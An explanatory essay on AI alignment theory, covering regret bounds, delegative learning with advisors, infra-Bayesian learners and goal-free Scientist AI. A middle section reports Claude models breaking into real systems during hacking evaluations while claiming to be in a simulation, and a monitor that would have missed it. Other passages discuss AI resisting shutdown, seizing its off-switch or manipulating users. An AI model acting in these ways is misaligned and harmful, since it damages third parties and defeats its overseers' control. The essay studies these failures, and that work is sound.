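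Evan Hubinger, who led the work that defined optimisers in terms of search, later proposed a version of intent alignment based on the objective that perfect inference would recover from a system's behaviour. He held that a system won't do anything people would judge to be bad if it is intent aligned and its capabilities hold up in new situations. Kosoy found it unclear what perfect inference would be, and gave the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. It is hard to say in what sense the researcher's capabilities fail to hold up.

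#### How much of the risk is left

Shah replied more broadly that intent alignment covers a large proportion of the ways AI could go wrong and seems easier to achieve than a complete solution. He illustrated the trade-off with a bet on whether 21 flips of a fair coin will produce more heads than tails. Machine A is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. Machine B never makes an error, but there is only a 50% chance of finishing it in time.

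Machine A gives the right answer about 97% of the time, because an error matters only when the count is close. Relying on machine B, and guessing when it isn't ready, gives the right answer 75% of the time. Shah did not intend this comparison as a model of AI risk, and it leaves out the correlated errors that worry Kosoy. Machine A's errors are independent and mostly cancel out, but a flaw in how a system forms its beliefs can push every judgement in the same direction.

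Kosoy added that an unlikely risk can still be urgent if it would be very bad and would take a long time to fix. The Alpha case met both conditions, because it would give Beta control over the real world, and people had already thought about such problems for some time without finding an easy solution.

### The bridge that a proof did not save

The two also disagreed about whether proofs can make AI safe. Shah imagined engineers who assume that the forces on a bridge will never exceed some value $K$ and prove that the bridge will therefore never collapse. The bridge collapses anyway because of resonance, which happens when small pushes arrive in time with its natural swing. Shah argued that it is very hard to find assumptions that hold in a complicated environment.

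Kosoy replied that a proof covering every force up to $K$ also covers resonance caused by forces below $K$. Shah answered that the engineers had chosen $K$ with wind and cars in mind and had set it too low because they had never thought of resonance. Kosoy responded that they would not have needed to think of it, since resonance follows from the equations of motion for even the simplest vibrating object.

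A standard formula shows what each of them has right. Treat the bridge as a weight on a spring of stiffness $k$. A steady push of size $F$ moves it by $F/k$, while the same push repeated in time with its swing eventually moves it by

$$\frac{F}{2\zeta k},$$

where $\zeta$ measures how quickly the swinging dies down. If $\zeta$ is 0.01, the bridge moves 50 times as far. Engineers who start from the equations of motion will find this factor whether or not they have heard of resonance. But if they assume that a push always moves the bridge by $F/k$, they can prove that it is safe, make no error in the proof, and still lose the bridge.

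Shah thought that confidence in safety usually comes from tests, and that proofs about a system in a messy environment often have to rest on unrealistic assumptions. He was not arguing against theory in general. Kosoy thought that tests need theory, especially when the stakes are high and the project is unlike anything before it. For example, engineers can't send a long series of spacecraft to Mars to see which ones fail, so they test the parts on Earth and need a theory to know what the results imply about Mars.

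*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* raises a related doubt about a form of indirect argument. The argument is that if an AI would score badly on its objective by seizing control of its own off-switch, then a proof that it will score well also shows that it won't seize the switch. The essay favours tackling problems like off-switch seizure directly.

Shah said he would change his mind if he saw a mathematical definition of safety that did not just shift the difficulty to something else, such as choosing a good set of hypotheses. He admitted that intent alignment also shifts the difficulty, in its case to defining "trying".

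### Models that said they were in a simulation

In 2026 a false assumption about the environment caused real harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Each test had a fictional target, and the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

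At first the company considered these incidents closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to have attacked real targets in the belief that they were part of the exercise. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew that reading and said that it should not have relied on the models' own statements for such strong claims about what they believed. The assessment examined three of the incidents in depth:

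| Model | Verdict by outcome | Verdict by stated belief | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Entered real systems | Honest mistake, since it said they were simulated | Ignored strong evidence that they were real and acted recklessly |
| Internal research model | Entered real systems, then stopped | Honest mistake, since it stopped on realising they were real | Tested whether they were real, but misread the results |
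| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a real company's systems | Honest mistake, since it said the company was part of the task | Didn't check whether it had permission |

Judging by outcome gives all three models the same verdict. That verdict depends on something outside the models, because the same choices would have harmed nobody if the test network had been isolated as planned. Judging by stated belief also gives all three the same verdict, because it treats each model like the drone with the bad map. Anthropic reached different verdicts by asking how the models had arrived at their beliefs and whether those beliefs had affected what they did.

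The case of Claude Mythos 5 worried the company most. The model had placed malicious software in a public repository, and real organisations' systems had installed it. Investigators showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real after about 1% of its actions. After 72% it described the results as part of the simulation, and after 27% it didn't consider whether they were real.

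Part of that gap could be reasonable, because the copies had not read the instructions that described a simulation. But the instructions justify only limited doubt. Suppose a model is initially 99% sure it is in a simulation, then sees four independent clues, each four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Its confidence should then fall to about 28%. Claude Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions.

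A model can avoid this conclusion by supposing that the simulation is good enough to produce the same clues. Claude Mythos 5 called its surroundings a "very elaborate simulated-internet environment", and the internal research model decided it was in a replica of the entire internet. Alpha is in the same position when Beta's simulation is perfect. But Claude Mythos 5 never systematically tested its theory, and some of its actions, such as looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, made little sense as part of an exercise.

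#### Did the belief matter?

To test whether the model acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic reran it from a point just before it committed to its plan, with added evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead with actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, with or without the added evidence. If it had gone ahead because it believed in the simulation, weakening that belief should have changed that rate.

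Given an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet, the model never used its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So it wasn't indifferent to harming real systems, but it stopped only when there was no doubt that the target was real.

In one exchange, the investigators asked the model for the probability that the target was real, and it answered 5%. Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth 1 if the target is simulated and nothing if it is real. Going ahead at 5% then makes sense only if attacking a real system is less than 19 times as bad as finishing the simulated exercise is good. A model that considered such an attack 1,000 times as bad would have to be about 99.9% sure that the target was simulated. When the investigators asked why it was going ahead, the model kept going and lowered its estimate to 1–2%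 or less. Across cases where it had admitted some chance of real harm, it claimed to be certain that the target was simulated 56% of the time after such a challenge, and it stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

Anthropic diagnosed both biased reasoning, which gives the model the wrong probabilities, and recklessness, which gives too little weight to harm. The model's choices alone can't show how much each contributed, because either could lead to the same choices, as with the lover of paintings and the gambler. The evidence for bias had to come from elsewhere, such as from copies of the model that judged the same material differently.

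Biased reasoning does not fit easily into Shah's division either. The model could recognise a real system, so it did not lack competence, and nothing suggests it wanted to hurt anyone. It misread the evidence in a way that let it continue its task. I would count this mainly as a failure of motivation, because an assistant that is trying to do what H wants has a reason to care whether it is doing so, and this one had hundreds of opportunities to check.

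Christiano's remark that a system can be aligned in some situations and not in others also fits what happened. When the investigators inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise, the model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then.

The incidents lend some support to Kosoy, since capable systems caused real damage while reasoning that they were in a simulation. But there was no Beta, and the idea of a simulation came from the instructions. Shah could also fairly say that a model with better motives would have stopped, which is why he wanted people to work on motives first.

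Claude Opus 4.7 is closer to the assistant with the apples. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the task because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional one. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. It was mistaken about what its operators wanted, and it responded to correction. But an assistant that weighed the inconvenience of asking a question against the harm of breaking into the wrong company would have checked first.

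The internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, which makes its record look best. But it continued the attack in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks its good behaviour may have been luck.

None of the models pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise or tried to hide what it had done. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Claude Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

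The investigators also tested a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat everything as simulated.

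## Proving guarantees about outcomes

Kosoy's alternative to intent alignment leaves the AI's motives out of the definition and tries to prove a limit on how badly its results can turn out. The limit applies to regret, the gap between the utility a system achieves and the utility that the best policy would have achieved in the same environment. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines regret for a system that gets a reward $r_n$ between 0 and 1 in every round $n$:

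$$U = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n, \qquad \mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less and the system's planning horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front of the sum keeps both utility and regret between 0 and 1.

Suppose a drone can land at either of two spots, one giving a reward of 1 per round and the other 0. It starts with no information about which is which, but it can switch at any time. If it tries both and then stays with the better one, it loses at most one round's reward. Its regret is therefore at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 for a horizon of 100 rounds and 0.0001 for a horizon of 10,000.

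A regret bound is a proved upper limit on how much worse a system does than one that knew its environment from the start, and it holds in every environment in a stated class. If the limit shrinks to zero as the horizon grows, the system eventually does almost as well as the informed one. The bound concerns only results, so it can hold both for a drone that plans its deliveries and for one that looks up its moves in a table.

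### Two doors

The drone lost little by experimenting because its mistake lasted only one round. Now suppose a robot faces two identical doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 in every round, and the other to a room that gives 0. The better room may be on the left or the right, and whichever door the robot enters locks permanently behind it.

If the robot goes left with probability $p$, its regret is $1-p$ in the world where the good room is on the left, and $p$ in the world where it is on the right. One of these numbers is at least 1/2, whatever $p$ is. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the robot never gets a second choice. A robot that stays outside gets no reward, so its regret is 1 in both worlds.

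The room that gives a reward of 0 is a trap. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the learner can neither ignore it nor risk trying it.

Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that somebody regularly resets the system to its starting point. Others compare the system with the best policy available from its current state. By that standard, a robot in the bad room performs perfectly, because all its actions there are equally useless. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees of this sort for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying random actions. That may be acceptable in a video game, but not in surgery or spacecraft control.

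Giving the robot a prior doesn't help either. If it assigns equal probability to the two worlds, its best expected utility is 1/2 unless someone tells it something about the doors.

### Asking an advisor

In delegative reinforcement learning, that knowledge comes from an advisor, such as a human pilot. In each round the system either acts or delegates to the advisor. If it delegates, the advisor's action has the same effect as if the system had taken it, and the system sees both the action and the result. If a robot's advisor knows the building, the robot delegates once and ends up in the good room.

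Delegating every time would not be enough, because the advisor may be mediocre. Kosoy calls an advisor $\epsilon$-sane if it meets two conditions:

- It never takes an action that loses value in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
- In every state, there is a long-run optimal action that it takes with a probability greater than $\epsilon$.

If only one of ten safe routes gives any reward, an advisor who picks among them at random is sane for any $\epsilon$ below 0.1. But a drone that always delegated to this advisor would get only a tenth of the reward it could.

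The system starts with a list of $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It gives them equal probabilities and then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each block of $T$ rounds, it picks one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. In each round, it works out the best action under that hypothesis.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis still on the list. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take the action in this state, the system delegates. Otherwise it takes the action.
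4. It updates the probabilities using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action.
5. It deletes any hypothesis whose probability has dropped below a threshold $\eta$. If it deletes the one it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check in step 3 until the block ends, and delegates if there are none.

The check in step 3 keeps the system out of traps. A sane advisor never enters one, so any action that the advisor might take is safe. The system can take an action it has never observed the advisor take, as long as the advisor could take it under every remaining hypothesis. The main risk is that step 5 deletes the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most $\eta(N-1)$.

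Suppose a drone has two hypotheses about a balcony. Under the first, the balcony is sound and is the best place to land, and the pilot lands there in 20% of the rounds he handles. Under the second, the balcony would collapse, and the pilot never lands there. Whenever the drone would otherwise land on the balcony, it delegates to the pilot. If he lands there, the second hypothesis must be false, and the drone can use the balcony by itself from then on. If he keeps landing elsewhere, the first hypothesis becomes less probable, and with $\eta = 0.05$ the drone deletes it after 14 delegations. A pilot who considers the balcony sound has a 4% chance of avoiding it 14 times in a row, in which case the drone would give up a good landing spot unnecessarily but wouldn't crash.

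The system delegates only when the advisor's choice can help settle a disagreement among its hypotheses about the advisor. Each delegation therefore provides information of at least order $\eta\epsilon$. The system is missing only $\ln N$ units of information at the start, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$.

With suitable values of $\eta$ and $T$, and a long enough horizon, Kosoy proves that in every one of the $N$ environments

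$$\mathrm{Reg} \le C\left(N^6 \ln N\left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\bar{t}$ measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound falls to a tenth of its value. The number of delegations grows about tenfold, so the share of rounds in which the system needs help falls to about a thousandth of what it was. Doubling the number of hypotheses $N$ requires a horizon at least 64 times as long to keep the same bound. The theorem doesn't give a value for the constant $C$, so it shows how quickly regret shrinks but not how large it is for a particular robot.

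#### How good the advisor has to be

In an earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the advisor sees the rewards, so the system has to learn what is valuable from the advisor's choices. This requires a much better advisor, whose most likely action is always the best one. The advisor may make fatal mistakes, but they must become rarer as the horizon grows. A commenter worked out that for a horizon of $t$ rounds, the system delegates about $t^{2/3}$ times. Over a million rounds, that is about 10,000 delegations, so the advisor's chance of a fatal mistake on each one has to be far below 1 in 10,000.

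Kosoy (2017) proved in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* that the weaker requirement of a sane advisor is enough if the system also sees the rewards. This version also allows for corrupt states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable, for instance because the system has manipulated the advisor. But the advisor must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state. Kosoy called this requirement still unrealistic for humans, since it assumes that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe.

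Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, since a real system almost never encounters exactly the same state twice. Their system asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is too different from those it has already asked about, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Both its regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

The drawback is that regret is now measured against the mentor rather than the best policy. A system that follows its mentor into a trap has no regret, whereas Kosoy's system can end up far better than its advisor. Plaut and colleagues also report that the bound grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is now the total number of rounds and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe how states differ. Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret per round to 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds with one dimension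 and $10^{22}$ rounds with ten.

They describe Kosoy's bound as growing in proportion to the number of states. The number of states doesn't appear in her formula, although it may affect $\bar{t}$. The formula does contain the number of hypotheses, and a realistic list of those would be enormous.

### When waiting is dangerous

If a disaster could strike in any round, every delay loses some long-term value. A sane advisor would therefore already have to be taking the best possible action against the disaster, and an AI could not improve on that. Kosoy relaxed the sanity condition by dividing the uncorrupted states into safe ones, where somebody has averted the disaster, and dangerous ones, where it could still strike. The advisor must be sane in safe states, but in dangerous states it may lose a little long-term value in each round.

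Let $\delta$ be the rate of this loss, which is essentially the chance of disaster per round, and let $\bar\tau$ be the expected time that the best policy needs to reach safety. If disasters tend to come much sooner than the planning horizon, and $\bar\tau$ is much shorter than that horizon, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{\delta\,\bar\tau^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/4}}.$$

In Kosoy's example, the world becomes safe once somebody enters the right code of $n$ binary digits, and until then disaster strikes with probability $1/n^5$ per round. The advisor types and deletes digits at random but has a fair chance of confirming the right code when it is on the screen. With 40 digits, the advisor would need about a trillion rounds to find the code, but disaster strikes after about 100 million on average. Someone who knew the code would need about 40 rounds and would face a risk of disaster of about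 1 in 2.5 million.

The AI has a short list of candidate codes, so it can enter them one by one and let the advisor confirm the right one. As $n$ grows, the AI's probability of disaster falls towards 0 while the advisor's rises towards 1. This proves that a system can be far more capable than the person who keeps it safe. But the AI's advantage comes entirely from its list, and the bound falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound requires a code 16 times as long.

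### Measuring results by the user's beliefs

An advisor who never enters a trap must know where all the traps are, and no real user does. Kosoy's subjective regret bound replaces that knowledge with whatever the user happens to believe. Let $H_\pi$ be the probabilities that the user gives to trajectories if the AI follows policy $\pi$, and let $u_H$ be the user's utility function. Subjective regret is then

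$$\max_{\pi^*}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim H_{\pi^*}}[u_H(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim H_\pi}[u_H(\tau)].$$

Kosoy has proposed as the main formal criterion of alignment that this quantity should approach zero as the horizon grows.

Take Alice again, who is 90% sure that her button creates paintings and values a painting created at 1 and one destroyed at −1. Suppose that an AI can inspect the wiring first, at a cost of 0.05, and that Alice believes a competent inspection would reveal the truth. Here is how four AIs score:

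| What the AI does | Expected utility by Alice's beliefs | Subjective regret |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects the wiring and presses only if the button creates paintings | 0.85 | 0 |
| Presses without looking | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Tries to help, but reads the wiring no better than a coin toss | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Reads the wiring perfectly and presses only if the button destroys paintings | −0.15 | 1.00 |

The AI in the third row is incompetent and the one in the fourth is malicious. A bound of 0.1 rules out both without anyone having to decide whether the fault is incompetence or malice, which is why Kosoy prefers such a bound to a definition that separates motivation from competence. The bound would also count against Alpha, the well-meaning AI that believed it was in a simulation, as long as the user did not share that belief.

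The criterion is outcome-based because it scores an AI by the results of its policy, regardless of the AI's internal workings. But it averages those results over the worlds the user considers possible, so it depends on the user's goals and beliefs, just as an intention-based definition would depend on the AI's.

The criterion also avoids the impossibility result about the two doors. If the user has no idea which room is good, the best available policy has an expected utility of 1/2, and a robot that goes left achieves it. Its subjective regret is zero even if it stays in the bad room forever. Critics can fairly call this a weak kind of safety. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues in reply that prior knowledge limits what anyone can guarantee, so a designer can reasonably ask only that the AI make the best use of what the designer knows.

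That essay also contains an early theorem of this type. In the theorem, an advisor acts on beliefs about the environment rather than knowledge of it. If those beliefs are well calibrated under the AI's prior, the AI converges to the policy that is best according to them.

Another worry is that an AI tied to the user's beliefs can't be much cleverer than the user. The first row of the table partly answers this, because Alice's beliefs favour an AI that finds out things she doesn't know. Kosoy also suggests letting the user's beliefs refer to computations that the user can't carry out. Someone who believes that a bridge will behave as the equations of motion predict doesn't need to be able to solve them if the AI can.

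### Learning what the user believes

To score well by the user's beliefs and values, an AI must find out what they are. In dialogic reinforcement learning, which Kosoy outlined as a preliminary design, the AI does this by asking the user questions. It states each question exactly in a formal language, for example by requesting the probability of some event or the expected value of some quantity. Few users could read the formal version, so the AI adds an explanation in ordinary language. The user first judges whether the explanation is clear and accurate, then answers the question if they can.

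A clever enough question from the AI might manipulate the person who reads it. Kosoy guards against this with quantilization, which means choosing at random from the better options instead of taking the best one. Suppose the AI draws questions from some ordinary source, keeps the most useful 10% and picks one of those at random. No question can then become more than ten times as likely as it was in the source. If one question in a million in the source is manipulative, the AI asks a manipulative one at most once in 100,000 times. This works only if useful questions are much easier to find than harmful ones, which Kosoy assumes.

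The AI also has to write the best case it can against each explanation, to guard against misleading ones. For physical actions, it starts with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing or imitating a human, and departs from it only as it learns what is safe. Before an irreversible step, it tells the user what would follow from each possible answer and asks for a firm decision.

A commenter on the original proposal remarked on how many parts the design had. Kosoy replied that most of the parts correspond to an assumption about users, for example that people can be manipulated or have limited access to their own beliefs.

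#### Users who change their minds

People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to evidence, so there may be no single set of beliefs to measure regret against. Kosoy therefore treats the situation as a game in which the user at each moment is a separate player, with the beliefs and values of that moment. The AI's policy should be an equilibrium of this game. Regret is the sum of the policy's departures from equilibrium, counted only for the players who come to exist.

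Suppose a woman is 60% sure that she should sell her house, and expects that after a week's thought she will be 90% sure whether to sell. If a right decision is worth 1 to her, a wrong one is worth 0, and a week's delay subtracts 0.1, then waiting is worth 0.8 and selling now is worth 0.6, so the AI waits. But if she expects a salesman to spend that week changing what she wants, her present self assigns no value to the resulting decision, and the AI has a reason to keep him away. Under the equilibrium policy, the AI therefore encourages changes in which people learn more about their values, and avoids changes that replace those values.

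### Ruling out only catastrophes

Kosoy pointed out a serious flaw in this criterion. The proof holds only if the AI's prior is good enough to model the user's beliefs accurately. If those beliefs are too complex for the AI, the bound guarantees nothing. A weaker AI can therefore be more dangerous than a stronger one, if it is able to do catastrophic damage but unable to understand that it shouldn't.

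Kosoy therefore added a second criterion, which asks only that running the AI should not make things worse than leaving it off. Choose some event $S$ that the AI could observe, such as the arrival of a better AI. Now compare two policies. One follows the safe baseline until $S$ happens, the other follows the AI's learning algorithm until $S$ happens, and from then on each does whatever is best by the user's beliefs. The AI's dangerousness is

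$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{baseline until } S] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{AI until } S].$$

If this is zero or negative for every $S$, the AI does no harm in expectation.

The event $S$ is meant to protect future opportunities. An AI might run a warehouse well while deleting records that its successor will need. Its results look fine until the successor takes over, but from then on the best achievable outcome is worse than it would have been under the baseline.

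The criterion also limits how long an AI can resist shutdown. Suppose the user tries to switch the AI off, and the baseline is to comply. Doing something irreversible to stop the user would permanently lose value, so it would count as highly dangerous. Blocking the switch harmlessly would lose value for as long as the block lasted. An AI with low dangerousness could therefore resist briefly at most before it would have to comply.

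An AI might meet this criterion even if it can't model the user fully. If it correctly predicts the answers to 300 questions drawn at random, it can be 95% confident of being wrong on fewer than about 1% of such questions, whatever its prior. It can then depart from the baseline only for actions that this tested knowledge shows to be safe.

Kosoy also argued that the criterion may be impossible to meet if the design needs debate to make answers trustworthy. An AI can verify how a user answers a question, but it can't verify that no later argument would change the user's mind, because it would have to check every possible argument.

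In 2021 Kosoy proposed a related "Hippocratic principle", that an AI shouldn't do anything the user believes would be worse than carrying on alone. Under the proposed protocol, the user regularly estimates the chances of success and failure. Suppose she thinks she has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the next hour. The AI draws five courses of action at random from its model of what she might do and picks the one it predicts she would later rate highest. Even if the AI misjudges them, the probability of a disaster is at most 5%, because at least one of the five would have to be disastrous and each has a 1% chance of being so. The AI takes over only if it can show that the expected benefit outweighs this added risk. The calculation relies on the user's 1% estimate being accurate.

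### What a small regret leaves open

A bound on average regret over a prior doesn't rule out a disaster in a single world. If the average regret over 1,000 equally probable hypotheses is 0.001, the regret could be 1 under one of them and 0 under the others. Kosoy's delegation theorem bounds the regret for every hypothesis on its list, but the bound has an extra factor of $N$. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves open how much harm an adversary could do by influencing part of the prior.

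The guarantee also depends on the size of the regret bound. Suppose an AI loses at least 0.3 of the achievable utility whenever it seizes its own off-switch. If its regret is at most 0.01, the probability that it seizes the switch is at most 1 in 30. The same bound would allow a 1% probability of an outcome that destroys everything of value.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like algorithms, has a deeper doubt about arguments of this form. Making a capable AI provably corrigible (willing to accept correction) seems very hard to him whenever he considers an actual algorithm, yet this argument derives corrigibility from a good score in one line. He can't find an error, but he suspects that the hard part is hidden somewhere.

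Kosoy compares the situation to cryptography, where a proof can show that a protocol resists every possible attack without listing the attacks. Such proofs take a lot of work and still rest on unproved assumptions, and Kosoy expects the same of proofs about AI.

Byrnes argues more specifically that nobody will be able to prove the bound. An AI that invents new concepts has to decide what to think about, try out ideas and keep the promising ones, much as a player learns to win a video game. He thinks this kind of search is dangerous by default, because controlling the off-switch would help with almost any goal. A proof that such an AI scores well would then have to address the AI's internal goals explicitly, which would bring back all the problems the bound seemed to avoid.

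Kosoy agrees that AI will need to learn how to think, and is trying to formalise this, but does not accept that it defeats the approach. In Kosoy's framework, a hidden goal appears as a malign hypothesis in the prior. Kosoy also says that a regret bound is a requirement for algorithms, not a description of how they work inside.

The comparison with cryptography is a better answer to Byrnes's first worry than to his second. If somebody proves a small enough regret bound for the right utility function, the conclusion about the off-switch follows. But cryptographers have proofs about protocols that people can run, and nobody has yet proved a useful regret bound for an AI that invents concepts.

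The bounds also cover only the actions in the model. A program running on a real computer can affect the world in other ways, for example by exploiting a fault in the operating system or making the memory chips emit radio signals. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

### When the truth is not on the list

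All the delegation theorems assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the system's hypotheses. An AI in the real world cannot meet this assumption, because the world contains the computer that runs it, along with people and other AIs at least as complex as it is.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two players in a game, each of whom assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself fall outside it, so a player who uses that strategy may violate the other's assumption. Researchers call this the grain of truth problem, and it is still open in general.

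The usual remedy is to assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best of a fixed set of strategies. Guarantees based on this comparison are weak or provably impossible in most settings beyond simple prediction. Kosoy's remedy, infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, allows hypotheses to be incomplete. A drone might hypothesise that the wind drops at night without assuming anything about traffic. Mathematically, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which the wind drops at night. The drone judges each policy by its worst expected result over that set.

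In the simplest version, robust bandits, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms. The true hypothesis $h$ gives a set $h(x)$ of possible outcome distributions for each arm $x$, and in every round an adversary picks any distribution from the set. The learner has to match

$$V = \max_x \min_{P\in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for outcome $y$. Suppose that route A pays between 0.4 and 0.9 on average, depending on unpredictable traffic, while route B always pays 0.6. Then $V$ is 0.6, and a drone that always takes route B has no regret, even if the traffic stays light all year and route A would have paid 0.9. The guarantee survives an environment that nobody can model fully, but it is weaker than an ordinary regret bound.

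#### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended these guarantees from bandits to a broader class of problems, including reinforcement learning with a small number of states. The bounds cover how much experience a learner needs, but not how much computation.

Computation is a serious obstacle. Even the ordinary delegation algorithm has to update a probability for every hypothesis in every round, which Plaut and colleagues call intractable without strong assumptions. Kosoy and Pathak found a case of robust bandits that a computer can handle efficiently. In this case, the arms and outcomes each form a ball in ordinary space, rewards are linear, and the average outcome under each hypothesis satisfies certain linear equations.

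The learner keeps a region of outcomes that it treats as possible. It picks the arm whose worst outcome within this region is best, plays it repeatedly, and enlarges the region if the average result falls outside. Because the region starts too small, the learner is too optimistic at first, which leads it to try arms it has little data on. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the learner needs few of them.

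This gives a total regret of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. Using the researchers' notes, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra reduced it to about $\sqrt{T}$ by ending each run of plays as soon as the results look wrong. No learner can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the average regret per round from 0.046 to 0.01 over 10,000 rounds.

Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis. No efficient method therefore exists unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe. In another example, a learner that knows the hypothesis can easily choose the best arm, but learning the hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak describe their result as a small step towards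 the efficient learners that alignment would need.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent represents each infinite set of distributions by a finite number of corner points and chooses the action with the best worst case. In an environment with uncertainty that no prior could reasonably describe, its worst-case regret was lower than that of ordinary learners.

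The agent also did well on Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing a thousand dollars. The agent took only the closed box, which is the more profitable policy. An ordinary learner assumes that its environment responds to its actions but not to its policy, and that assumption fails here.

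Neither 2026 result covers traps, which are choices that do lasting damage, or a user whose beliefs the system must learn. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request by Kosoy for her research group CORAL, lists navigating traps among the things that a planned theory of "metacognitive agents" should explain. CORAL then consisted of Kosoy and Appel and was spending about $400,000 a year. The request was for a third researcher's salary and raised nothing on the site where it was posted, though Pathak had joined the group by October 2026.

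## Building prediction without goals

The lover of paintings and the gambler press the button on the same occasions, so an observer can't tell from their choices what each woman wants and what she believes. An engineer could instead build a system that has beliefs but no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero, an organisation that is developing the idea.

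Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but removes the goal-directedness, and its only affordance is reporting probabilities.

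A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a classifier trained in the standard way to give accurate probabilities is not. Suppose the pizza drone's camera shows headlights, and the probability of a highway given headlights is 0.32. The classifier gets the best standard training score by reporting exactly 0.32. If engineers count highways twice in the score, the best report rises to nearly 0.5. Bengio and colleagues call this extra weight a preference because the engineers have arbitrarily favoured one answer. It is a very mild preference, since the classifier does nothing to make the drone fly over more highways.

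By the same standard, a language model that has only learned to model human text has no goals of its own. It gains them when developers train it to please users, or temporarily when a prompt describes a character who has goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes sycophancy to training models to please users, because this teaches them to "care" about the consequences of what they write. Imitating people may also cause problems, and *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that it could explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AIs, which serves no goal a user gave them.

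### Theories and answers

Scientist AI consists of a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories, which are causal explanations of the data stated in ordinary or formal language, and gives more weight to those that are shorter and predict the data better. The inference machine gives the probability of a possible answer to a question, averaged over the theories. This average can't be calculated exactly, so a neural network approximates it, trained partly on synthetic examples from the world model.

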